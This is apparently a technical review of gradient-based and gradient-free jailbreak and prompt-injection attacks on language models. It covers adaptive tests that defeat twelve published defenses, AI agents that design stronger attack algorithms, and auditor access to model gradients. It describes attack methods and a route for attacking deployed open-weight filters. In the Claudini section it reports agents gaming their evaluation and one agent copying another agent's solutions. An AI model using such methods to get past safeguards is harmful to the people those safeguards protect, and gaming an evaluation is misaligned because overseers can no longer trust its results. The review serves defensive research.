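The average difference between the two versions was close to zero. One version often did much better than the other on individual runs, but this mostly disappeared when the researchers averaged several runs per example. In the most precise of the three plotted results, the gradient version's loss was lower by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. For 50 examples, this gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.7. The data therefore fit anything from a small disadvantage to a loss 0.9 lower, which would make the target about 2.5 times as likely. A large average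 benefit is improbable in this setting, but a modest one is possible.

Hofer and colleagues made the same change to their GCG attack on Qwen3-4B, for tasks involving email, files and workplace chat. The table compares their result with the two tests on Llama-2-7B described earlier.

| Test | What counts as success | With gradients | With random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Model prints the exact target phrase | 94% | 78% |
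| *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* | Judge finds the reply harmful | 45% | 42% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Agent carries out a planted instruction | About 25% | About 33% |

Only the exact-phrase test shows a clear advantage for gradients, and its measure of success is the closest to what GCG optimizes. In the other two tests, the model has to do something more after it produces the target, and a better search for the target may not help with that.

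GCG's way of ranking tokens may also waste some of the information in the gradient. Gradient-based estimates are less accurate when a candidate token's embedding is farther from the current token's. According to *Faster-GCG* (2024), GCG ignores this distance, so its shortlist can leave out better tokens. The same paper found that about 6 percent of GCG's tests repeated suffixes it had already tried.

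*TAO-Attack* similarly criticizes GCG's score for mixing the direction of a change with its size. Suppose one token is at distance 1 from the current one, exactly in the direction that lowers the loss, and another is at distance 5 but only partly in that direction, with a cosine of 0.3. If the gradient has length 1, the predicted improvements are 1 × 1 = 1 and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. GCG ranks the distant token higher, although the prediction for it is less reliable. So even if a test finds no benefit from GCG's shortlist, using the same gradient more carefully might still help.

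### A fuller experiment

None of these tests combines gradients with the framing text that makes random search so effective. A fuller experiment would compare gradient-chosen and random candidates in the same attack, each with and without the framing text. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, system prompt, target string, starting suffix, number of optimized tokens, FLOPs, stopping rule and number of replies judged. If gradients help only without the framing text, they are mainly a substitute for a good starting prompt. If they help in both cases, attackers with the weights have an advantage that others can't match by writing a better prompt.

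The gradient adds very little compute to a step that tests 512 candidates. But random search tests only one candidate per step, so computing a new gradient each time would quadruple the compute per step. The gradient version could avoid most of this increase by reusing the gradient until the suffix changes.

The researchers would also have to compare the versions at several compute budgets. Howe and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single budget, because success rises with compute. Using gradients might make it faster to find a jailbreak without raising the success rate of a long search.

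The sample would have to be fairly large. With 300 requests per version and success rates near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 8 percentage points. Using the same requests for every version and repeating each search from several starting points would reduce that margin. If each search takes about an hour, running four versions once on 300 requests would take 1,200 hours of chip time per model, or about $2,400 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

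## Twelve defenses tested by four kinds of attacker

The comparisons so far mostly concern models that rely on ordinary safety training, but researchers have also proposed many additional defenses, from protective prompts to filters that screen what a model reads. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 of these defenses using gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human participants. Success rates exceeded 90 percent against most of them, although the papers that proposed the defenses had mostly reported rates near zero.

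### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs a fixed set of known attacks against a defense. An adaptive test uses attacks designed or tuned for that defense, which a real attacker might try after the standard ones failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

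Static tests can miss a weakness completely. Nasr and colleagues ran many of their experiments in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where AI agents handle email, travel bookings and workplace chat while reading text that may contain planted instructions. AgentDojo's standard injection failed against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in all 80 scenarios, even though the model had no added defense. A search that kept revising its injections succeeded in 75 percent of those scenarios. Yet *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight prompt injection benchmarks and found that all of them used only static attacks.

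Researchers in image recognition ran into the same problem years earlier. Attackers make tiny changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and they usually find those changes by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Their attacks completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other.

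One of their methods shows what adapting an attack can involve. Suppose a defense rounds the brightness of every pixel to the nearest ten before classifying the image. A tiny change in brightness usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack gets no guidance. If g is the rounding and f is the classifier, the attacker can run both normally to get the output, but work backward as if g had changed nothing:

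gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at g(x)

The estimate is slightly wrong at each step, but it is good enough to find an attack over many steps.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke 13 more image defenses, even though the designers had already tried adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each needs careful tuning. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the image defenses that have held up either scale poorly to large models or guarantee protection only against extremely small changes.

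Nasr and colleagues think current tests of language-model defenses are worse than the tests of image-model defenses a decade ago. Many researchers reuse a fixed list of jailbreaks or run a general attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

### One loop for all four attackers

All four kinds of attacker repeatedly propose prompts, score them, select the promising ones, and use the results to update how they produce the next batch.

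| Attacker | Source of new prompts | Score | What changes between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Token swaps that the gradient ranks highly | Loss on the target string | The suffix |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model | Probability of a target text, sometimes with a classifier's rating | The language model's weights |
| Search | A language model that revises earlier attempts | Another model's rating from 1 to 10 | The pool of earlier attempts |
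| People | Their own ideas | Whether the agent carried out the planted task | Their prompts and strategy |

For reinforcement learning, the researchers started with a closed model that had no safety training and gave it the methods section of each defense's paper. In each session, the model wrote a prompt, received the target's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions per test case, or 160 attempts, and adjusted the model's weights to favor text from sessions that scored above average. If four sessions scored 2, 3, 3 and 8, the average would be 4, so the adjustment would make text like the last session's more likely and text like the other three's less likely.

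The search kept a pool of earlier attempts. At each step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read some of them along with their results and wrote eight new ones. A second model rated the outcomes from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no rating would not have shown partial progress. Each scenario had a limit of 800 queries.

The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, in which shorter successful prompts earned more points. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each submission. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense, so they had less information than the reinforcement learning attacker.

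The attacks that didn't use gradients still often used more than output text. Against the two jailbreak defenses, the reinforcement learning score combined a HarmBench classifier's rating with the probability that the target model gave to the harmful target text. An attacker would need access to the model's output probabilities to compute this score. Against the filters, the search received each filter's confidence score.

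### Results by defense

The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The search-attack results are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is a modified version of Llama-3.3-70B, and MELON, which was tested on an unmodified Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Search | 99% |
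| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Same | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model to break off harmful replies | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in its data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Similar training, tested on agents | Search | 96% |
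| Protect AI | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a second model from repeating a secret word | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

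Only the tests of RPO and circuit breakers concern jailbreaks. The other ten concern prompt injection, so the study provides much less evidence about jailbreaks than a reader might expect from a test of twelve defenses.

Schwinn and Geisler's embedding attack had also reached 100 percent success against circuit breakers, but it could not be typed into a chat window. The new attack wrote ordinary text. However, its score included the HarmBench classifier's rating, and an attacker trained on such ratings can learn to fool the classifier instead of the target. Something similar happened in the StruQ tests, where the attacker earned high scores by repeating a string many times so that the model would echo it. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to rule out false successes like these.

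The results for MELON give a rough measure of how much tailoring an attack to a defense improves it. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about how MELON worked. When the researchers gave it a full description, it found injections that triggered the unwanted action in the first run but not the second, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

PIGuard resisted attacks best among the filters, but it also blocked a lot of ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with no defense and 39 percent with PIGuard.

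Success rates above 90 percent also depended on the model behind the defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75 percent of the time with no defense and between 47 percent (for Spotlighting) and 81 percent with the seven defenses tested on it. A fall from 75 to 47 percent over 80 scenarios is larger than chance would usually produce, which counts against Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defenses based on prompts add no robustness. However, the search varies considerably from run to run, and the researchers expect more parallel attempts to raise its success rate on this model.

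The tests excluded defenses that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

Later work supports the case for adaptive testing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1-8B had higher success rates than static attacks against every type of defense. Each of the six uses either a search over prompts or reinforcement learning. Geng and colleagues also got past many defenses with a gradient-free attack that rewrites its injection based on how the previous one failed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and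 colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute succeeded against leading deployed safeguards without gradients or output scores.

### The search compared with people

Nasr and colleagues compared the search with the human participants on 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both had attacked. The search succeeded in 20 of them (69 percent) within its 800 queries. At least one person succeeded in every scenario.

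The 100 percent figure treats all the participants as a single attacker. Usually fewer than 500 people tried a given scenario, but even a few hundred weak attackers can have a high combined success rate. The search ran only once per scenario.

The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 percent, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse. People may also have put more effort into some scenarios than others.

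The share of human submissions that succeeded is an even less reliable measure. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions worked without PromptGuard and 23.8 percent worked with it. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier. More likely, the two challenges drew different people or different amounts of effort.

### The only gradient attack in the study

These experiments made little use of gradients. According to the appendix, the researchers ran GCG as originally published, with the loss as its score, and only against RPO. RPO's designers had also used gradients, to find the protective text it adds to a prompt.

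GCG succeeded 96 percent of the time and reinforcement learning 98 percent. On 100 requests, chance could easily produce that difference, which would be only two requests. The result suggests that an attacker with output probabilities could do about as well against this defense as one with gradients. It doesn't show which attack was more efficient, because Nasr and colleagues did not equalize compute.

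They nevertheless judge current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, know the method well, since both co-wrote the GCG paper and Carlini ran the gradient attack in this study. But their experiment gives this judgment little support. GCG nearly matched reinforcement learning on RPO, the only defense it was tested against, and the appendix mentions no special tuning for that defense.

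They cite wider experience with these attacks, which they describe as slow, expensive, heavily dependent on settings and often less effective than expert humans. Hofer and colleagues similarly attribute GCG's lower success against AI agents to unstable optimization at reasonable compute budgets.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense, so the lack of gradient results for the other 11 defenses isn't evidence that gradient attacks would have failed. Other researchers later attacked Meta-SecAlign with gradients.

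### Why gradients work better on images

With image classifiers, simple gradient attacks break defenses far more reliably than people can. Shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* The attacks tried to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. On Vicuna, the better of two text attacks succeeded at most 8 percent of the time, even though it could change 30 tokens. On Mini GPT-4, which connects an image reader to an unmodified Vicuna, optimizing an image produced the phrase every time, within 500 steps.

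The text attacks did poorly, but they might have missed text that would work. To check, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles with known solutions for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. After the word "Barack", the model nearly always continues with "Obama". But if "The first name [" comes before "Barack", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers tried up to a million short token sequences to find openings that led to such rare continuations, then used the two text attacks to search for any opening with the same effect.

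| Attack | Puzzles solved | Puzzles solved with ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The attacks usually missed solutions that simple trial and error had already shown to exist. GCG came later and is much stronger than GBDA, so these figures don't measure how often GCG would fail.

Image attacks share an advantage with embedding attacks because both can change many numbers by tiny amounts, whereas text attacks can only replace whole tokens. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. In the Vicuna experiments, the goal was a toxic phrase in both cases, so the type of input is the most likely reason for the gap.

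Jailbreaks add a second difficulty, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position* as the lack of a clear objective. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, and the loss measures that directly. No formula defines a harmful answer, so attackers optimize for a substitute, such as a reply that begins "Sure, here is". Rando and colleagues also call optimization over text "close to random search" in efficiency, which fits the earlier experiments where random tokens did about as well as tokens shortlisted using the gradient.

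People are also better equipped to attack language models by hand than image classifiers, because they have long practice in persuading, misleading and rewording but cannot see which pixels to alter in a photograph. Rando and colleagues argue that the strongest attacks on language models now often come from human experts, whereas the strongest attacks on image classifiers came from optimization with full access to the model.

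These differences change what a failed gradient attack means. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when attacks without gradients outperform those with them. Someone with full access can run any attack that an outsider can, so this result suggests that the defense has only hidden the gradient. With language models, attacks without gradients often beat GCG even when nobody has tried to hide the gradient. A low success rate for GCG may therefore reflect the difficulty of searching text more than the safety of the model.

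## AI agents that improve gradient attacks

Gradient attacks have many settings, and researchers who compare attacks often leave GCG's settings at their 2023 values. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each needs careful tuning. In *Claudini*, researchers gave that work to AI coding agents. They provided 33 published attacks with their results and a program that scores any new attack under a fixed compute budget, and told the agents to write a better attack. The agents write the search program that produces jailbreak prompts, whereas in PAIR and TAP a language model writes the prompts itself.

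An agent reads the earlier results, writes a new search program, runs it on a cluster and uses the outcome to plan its next attempt. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6, a $200 subscription and five A100 chips.

### What the agents had to build on

Most of the 33 attacks are derived from GCG. Their main changes are meant to make better use of each gradient or reduce the compute needed to test candidates.

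**Momentum.** GCG's shortlist depends on a single gradient, which can change a great deal when one token changes. MAC, a 2024 variant, ranks tokens by a running average of the gradients:

mₜ = μ · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ) · gₜ

Suppose that "poem" scores −1.0 and then −0.2 in two steps of a haiku search, while "tax" scores 0.5 and then −1.1. GCG would rank "tax" above "poem" in the second step. If μ is 0.5 and the average starts from the first step's scores, "poem" averages −0.6 and "tax" −0.3, so "poem" still ranks higher. The gain in jailbreaks is small. In *TAO-Attack*'s experiments, MAC succeeded on 56 percent of AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B, and GCG on 54 percent.

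**Better candidate scoring.** GCG can prefer a distant token that lies only partly in the right direction. TAO-Attack checks the direction first. If a swap moves the embedding by Δ and g is the gradient, it computes

cosine = −g · Δ / (‖g‖ ‖Δ‖)

and keeps the tokens with the highest values. It then picks among them at random, favoring those with the largest predicted improvement, −g · Δ. A token with a cosine of 1 survives this filter, and one with a cosine of 0.3 probably doesn't, however far away it is. The full attack succeeded on every request against Llama-2-7B, but it also uses a different loss that penalizes refusals, so the result doesn't measure the scoring rule alone.

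ADC (adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimization) starts with a blend of tokens at each position, such as 60 percent "poem", 30 percent "verse" and 10 percent "write". The model receives the corresponding blend of embeddings, which the search can adjust in small steps, as in an embedding attack. ADC then limits how many tokens each blend may contain. If the model currently gets w of the target's tokens wrong, averaged over recent steps, the limit is about 2ʷ. With three wrong tokens, a blend can contain eight candidates, and with none wrong, only one. Because the blends narrow gradually, less is lost in the final rounding to single tokens, the step where simpler conversions of embeddings into text fail.

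Soft-GCG, which Cakar and colleagues introduced, hardens its blends with a falling temperature τ. If φ holds the scores of the tokens at one position, their weights are

weights = softmax((φ + noise) / τ)

Ignoring the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 62 and 38 percent when τ is 2. When τ is 0.1, the first token gets 99.995 percent. On Llama-2-7B, a Soft-GCG run took about 2.5 minutes and plain GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware, which is the reported 33-fold speedup. With 500 steps instead of 2,000, the speedup was about 43-fold, but the results were less consistent.

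Soft-GCG's speedup is easier to trust than its success rates, because Cakar and colleagues measured success with keyword matching. Despite the speedup, Soft-GCG's keyword success rate on Google's Gemma 3 models fell as model size increased, from 58 percent with 1 billion parameters to 34 percent with 4 billion and zero with 12 billion.

Probe Sampling uses a small model to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on the target model. A 0.5-billion-parameter model needs about one-fourteenth the compute of a 7-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model screened 512 candidates and kept 64 (an invented number), the step would take as much compute as about 101 runs of the larger model instead of 512.

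Estimating the gradient instead of computing it saves much less computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that estimates the gradient from the model's internal activity during a forward pass, without a backward pass. But the backward pass accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the operations in a standard GCG step.

### Forcing random tokens

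In *Claudini*'s main experiment, the agents had to force a model to print ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The attack controlled 15 tokens, with no request before them, and could use 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

Attacks on random targets are easier to interpret than jailbreaks. A model may already be close to complying with a harmful request, so a lucky phrase can be enough to jailbreak it. No framing text or weakness in safety training makes ten unrelated tokens likely, so an attack on a random target can succeed only by searching well. The task is possible in principle, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 the target holds about 150 bits of information and the suffix about 225, and the suffix has room for an instruction to repeat the target.

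The researchers compared the agents with Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings. Optuna tried 100 combinations for each of 25 published attacks, while Claude had 100 experiments in total. The table shows the average loss on Qwen2.5-7B. The test targets were not used in the search.

| Attack | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best published attack, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
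| The same attack, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Best by GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Best by GPT-5.5, without a shortcut | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Best by Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The size of these values indicates that they are averages per token, although the paper's formula sums the tokens' losses. A test loss of 2.45 then means the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about 9 percent, and a loss of 0.26 means about 77 percent.

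Claude's advantage varied across the five models the researchers attacked. The next table gives the test loss on two of them and the average of all five. RAILS is the gradient-free search that starts from random tokens.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best attack | 0.27 | 4.49 | 1.85 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.26 |
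| GCG, default settings | 7.62 | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Random search, default settings | 12.03 | 9.82 | 12.33 |
| RAILS, default settings | 12.71 | 11.11 | 13.01 |

I-GCG is a variant that adjusts how the gradient passes back through the model's layers. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG beat all of Claude's attacks, and even GCG with default settings beat the Claude attack with the best average. This is surprising because Llama-2-7B was one of the three models Claude worked on. Claude's attacks did well on Llama-3-8B, which Claude had not used.

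The last two rows are evidence about what gradients add. A model that gave every token in Llama-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, so random search and RAILS achieved almost nothing on this task, while GCG made progress. In the earlier jailbreak test on the same model, GCG and the bare version of RAILS had success rates within a few points of each other. Gradients therefore seem to matter far more for forcing an arbitrary output than for getting a model to start a reply it could easily have given. However, the attacks also differ in other ways, and the researchers had removed the framing text and starting suffix that random search normally uses.

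### How the agents found their improvements

The agents mostly combined existing attacks and adjusted their settings. Claude's first attempt merged GCG with momentum and several other additions, and reached a loss of 5.24. Combining ADC with the gradient adjustment from I-GCG lowered the loss to 0.54 after some tuning. Later, merging two ADC versions and then trying 46 variants that changed only settings lowered it to 0.12. Kimi K2.6 found the same combination in a separate run, with different values for three settings. The researchers suspect that both agents may have stopped at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve.

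New ideas were rare, and most were ways to escape when the search got stuck. One version counted the steps since the last improvement and randomly replaced some tokens when the count grew too high. Another returned to its best earlier state before making such a change.

The agents reached much lower training losses with the library of earlier attacks. When they started with GCG alone, Claude's best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Both agents still had internet access, and Claude used it to find Probe Sampling and download a small model to use with it. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

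Some of the agents' apparent progress came from gaming the evaluation. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for random starting points that happened to work well, and start each search from the previous best suffix. The training loss fell sharply, but the attacks did no better on new targets. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 noticed that the suffix was longer than the target, so it could place the target in the starting suffix. The researchers left that version out of the main comparison and told the agent to stop. In another run, GPT-5.5 saw that Claude was using the same chips for a parallel experiment, looked at Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers restarted that run from an earlier point.

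They regard the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Each experiment was a complete attack run, which left the agents little room to test a partial idea or study why an attack failed.

### Results on models trained to resist attacks

The researchers then applied the attacks from the random-token task to Meta-SecAlign, a Llama-3 model trained to ignore instructions in its data. They used 50 ordinary tasks, such as rewriting an email. Each task's data contained a handwritten instruction to print the word "Hacked", followed by 20 tokens. The attacks optimized those tokens directly on Meta-SecAlign, but no agent had worked on this model or on prompt injection.

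On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best attacks from Claude and Kimi each made the model print the word every time, compared with 82 percent for the best tuned baseline. GPT-5.5's best attack reached 92 percent. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's attack succeeded 92 percent of the time and Claude's 84 percent.

These rates are for sequences of tokens fed directly into the model. Some might change when converted to text and back, because the tokenizer can split the same characters into different tokens. An attacker who plants text in a web page would need sequences that stay the same.

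In a separate experiment, the agents worked directly on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open safety classifier. In two independent runs, their best attacks succeeded on 80 and 75 percent of 40 new harmful requests, compared with 48 percent for the best existing attack. An earlier version of *Claudini* reported up to 40 percent for the agents' attacks and 10 percent or less for existing ones. The agents' attacks were well ahead in both versions, but the existing attacks' rate rose almost fivefold between them, which suggests that the absolute rates depend heavily on how the test is run.

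### Adapting an attack to one defense

Getting a model to print a fixed word is much easier than getting an AI agent to call a tool with the right details. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task in *Heads of Security* while evaluating their own defense. Some of them also worked on *Claudini*, so they had reasons to want both a strong defense and a strong attack.

The defense changes a model's attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on information from earlier ones. A small set of trained gates limits how much each part of attention can draw on untrusted text. To attack the defense, GPT-5.6-Sol used 50 trials and six development tasks to improve Kimi's best attack from *Claudini*. The researchers tested the chosen version on other tasks by converting every suffix to text and running the agent to see whether it called the attacker's tool.

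On 100 goals from the InjecAgent benchmark, Kimi's unmodified attack succeeded 2 percent of the time against GPT-OSS-20B with the gates. The adapted attack succeeded on 90 percent of goals if any suffix saved during the search could count, and on 84 percent if only the final suffix counted. A tester who used only the unmodified attack would have thought the defense nearly perfect. The gates still helped, since the adapted attack needed roughly three times as much compute to reach a 50 percent success rate with them as without them.

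Shilov and colleagues also used these goals to test RL-Hammer, a gradient-free attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | RL-Hammer | Adapted gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 97% | 95% |
| Trained to ignore instructions in data | 85% | 100% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 90% |

Without the gates, the gradient attack had little or no advantage over RL-Hammer. With them, it succeeded nine times as often. The comparison favors the gradient attack because it searched separately for each goal, whereas RL-Hammer trained one attacker and used it on new goals. The gap may also exist because reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and the attacker trained against the gates succeeded in only 3.2 percent of its training attempts. A loss shows whether an attack is getting closer even when every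 attempt fails. Output probabilities would show that too, so the result is stronger evidence that attackers benefit from a numerical score than that they benefit from gradients.

A lower loss didn't guarantee success. During development, the version with the lowest average loss (0.245) failed on all six tasks, while one with a loss of 0.344 succeeded on three. The perfect result on Meta-SecAlign-70B wasn't repeated in tool use. The adapted attack made the model carry out the planted action in only 6 of 20 cases, even with five times the compute per attack that *Claudini* had allowed on that model. It succeeded in 12 of 20 cases against the same Llama model without a defense.

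### Under-tuned attacks and earlier comparisons

Tuning GCG's settings with Optuna on Qwen2.5-7B alone lowered its loss on all five models, reducing the average from 4.43 to 3.26. The best of the 33 published attacks with default settings reached 3.23, so several years of new variants had gained little more on this task than careful tuning of the original. *Claudini* recommends comparing new attacks with tuned versions of old ones.

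Comparisons that ran GCG with its standard settings, including the test of five attacks on ten models, probably understate how well gradient attacks can work. It is unclear by how much, because a lower loss on random tokens may not produce many more harmful replies. Tuning can also make an attack worse overall. Optuna lowered ADC's loss on Qwen2.5-7B from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its average loss over five models from 4.47 to 6.03.

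The agents' best attacks also use gradients differently from GCG. Random proposals can replace GCG's shortlist, but ADC uses the gradient for every update to the blend. The earlier tests that found little benefit from gradients therefore provide little evidence about attacks of this kind.

### Agents that improve attacks without gradients

AI agents can also improve attacks that use only text. In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrote a program that generates jailbreak prompts, keeping each change that raised the program's score. On models not used in development, the prompts succeeded 17.0 percentage points more often than the best existing collection of jailbreaks. The whole project cost $116, took about 15 hours and used no GPUs of its own. However, the existing collections were fixed, so developers had had time to train models against them.

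A second experiment in the paper is better evidence that automated research itself helps. Three agents started from the same program and attacked GPT-4.1. Late in the run, the average success rate was 46 percent for the agent that could change only numerical settings, 64 percent for the one that could also add new templates, and 79 percent for the one that could rewrite the entire program.

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a research loop of this kind against AI coding agents, without access to model internals. Their attacks succeeded on 47.0 percent of new tasks, compared with 32.8 percent for the strongest alternative. Different language models developed the two sets of attacks, which could explain some of the gap.

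None of these projects tried to improve random search the way they improved GCG's descendants. The published *Claudini* results include random search and RAILS only with default settings, so a lack of tuning may explain part of these two methods' large deficit on random tokens. A fair test would give one agent a library of gradient attacks and another a library of attacks that use output probabilities, with the same number of experiments and the same compute per attack.

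### Open weights and the risk of misuse

The *Claudini* researchers published all the attacks their agents found. They see limited potential for serious misuse because the attacks are not dramatically stronger than earlier ones and require access to the target model's gradients. Cakar and colleagues, who published Soft-GCG, also expect the need for model weights to limit immediate harm, but don't think it should count as a lasting safeguard.

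Open models offer no such protection, and both models that *Claudini* attacked in its security tests, Meta-SecAlign and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, are open. The compute is also affordable. One chip running at 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 2.8 hours to perform the 10¹⁸ FLOPs allowed for each attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which would cost less than $6 at a rental price of $2 an hour.

Better gradient attacks add little for someone who wants harmful answers from a model on their own computer, since fine-tuning would already remove its refusals. The risk is greater when another organization runs the open model as a filter or an agent, which is how safety classifiers and models hardened against prompt injection are meant to be used. The attacker can't fine-tune the deployed copy, but they can download an identical one, compute a suffix on it and send the text to the deployed system. The operator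 could make this harder by fine-tuning the model privately or by filtering out improbable text, which would probably catch the largely unreadable suffixes found for the safeguard model.

The researchers' argument is stronger for closed models, since suffixes computed on surrogates have rarely transferred to recent closed models. *Claudini* tested its algorithms on new models but computed fresh suffixes on each one, so its results don't show whether better optimization also makes the suffixes themselves transfer.

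## The proposal to give outside testers gradient access to closed models

Outside testers can't run gradient attacks on a closed model unless its developer lets them, and attacks computed on open models rarely transfer to recent closed ones. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue that auditors need much more access than the ability to send prompts, and propose ways to provide it without releasing the weights.

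### Why auditors want gradients

Auditors look for a system's worst behavior, and Casper and colleagues argue that gradients make this search more effective and efficient. Their clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where gradient attacks do much better than unguided searches. They add that many attacks without gradients are indirect versions of gradient attacks. Some estimate the gradient from many queries, and others compute an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, steps that an auditor with gradient access could skip.

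The researchers who proposed giving outside testers gradient access concede that gradients are harder to use on text and that some attacks that don't use gradients are competitive against language models. But they think auditors should use both kinds, because gradient attacks find unintelligible strings that a person would almost never try. Later evidence weakens this argument, since random search finds similar strings using only output probabilities.

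The argument for gradient access is stronger for attacks on embeddings and inner layers, which depend on gradients. Casper and colleagues suggest that models resistant to these attacks are likely to resist attacks on their ordinary inputs too, although the experiments they cite as support used image models.

Besides gradient access, Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to study a model's internal activity, fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities, and read documents about its development.

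*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which shows how the system would behave in practice and avoids some risks of deeper access. It does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

### What a failed gradient attack shows

An auditor with gradient access can run every attack an outsider can, as well as attacks that require gradients. If all of these attacks fail, that is better evidence of robustness than a few failed prompts. How much better depends on how often the attacks find a weakness when there is one.

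Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a serious weakness. If the attack would miss such a weakness with probability m, the chance that the weakness exists after a failed attack is

m / (1 + m)

If handwritten prompts miss 70 percent of weaknesses, a test that finds none lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that the model has one from 50 to 41 percent. A gradient attack that misses only 20 percent would lower it to 17 percent. But a badly tuned gradient attack could also miss 70 percent, and its failure would be no more reassuring than that of the handwritten prompts.

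Badly tuned attacks have misled researchers before, as in the first embedding tests of circuit breakers. Auditors could estimate their attack's miss rate by having the developer plant trigger phrases in a copy of the model and counting how many the attack finds. The organizers of a 2024 competition planted trigger phrases in this way.

Tuning an attack also takes time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

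### What developers and regulators offer

The EU code lists gradients, activations and logits (the raw scores behind output probabilities) as examples of adequate access for evaluators. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

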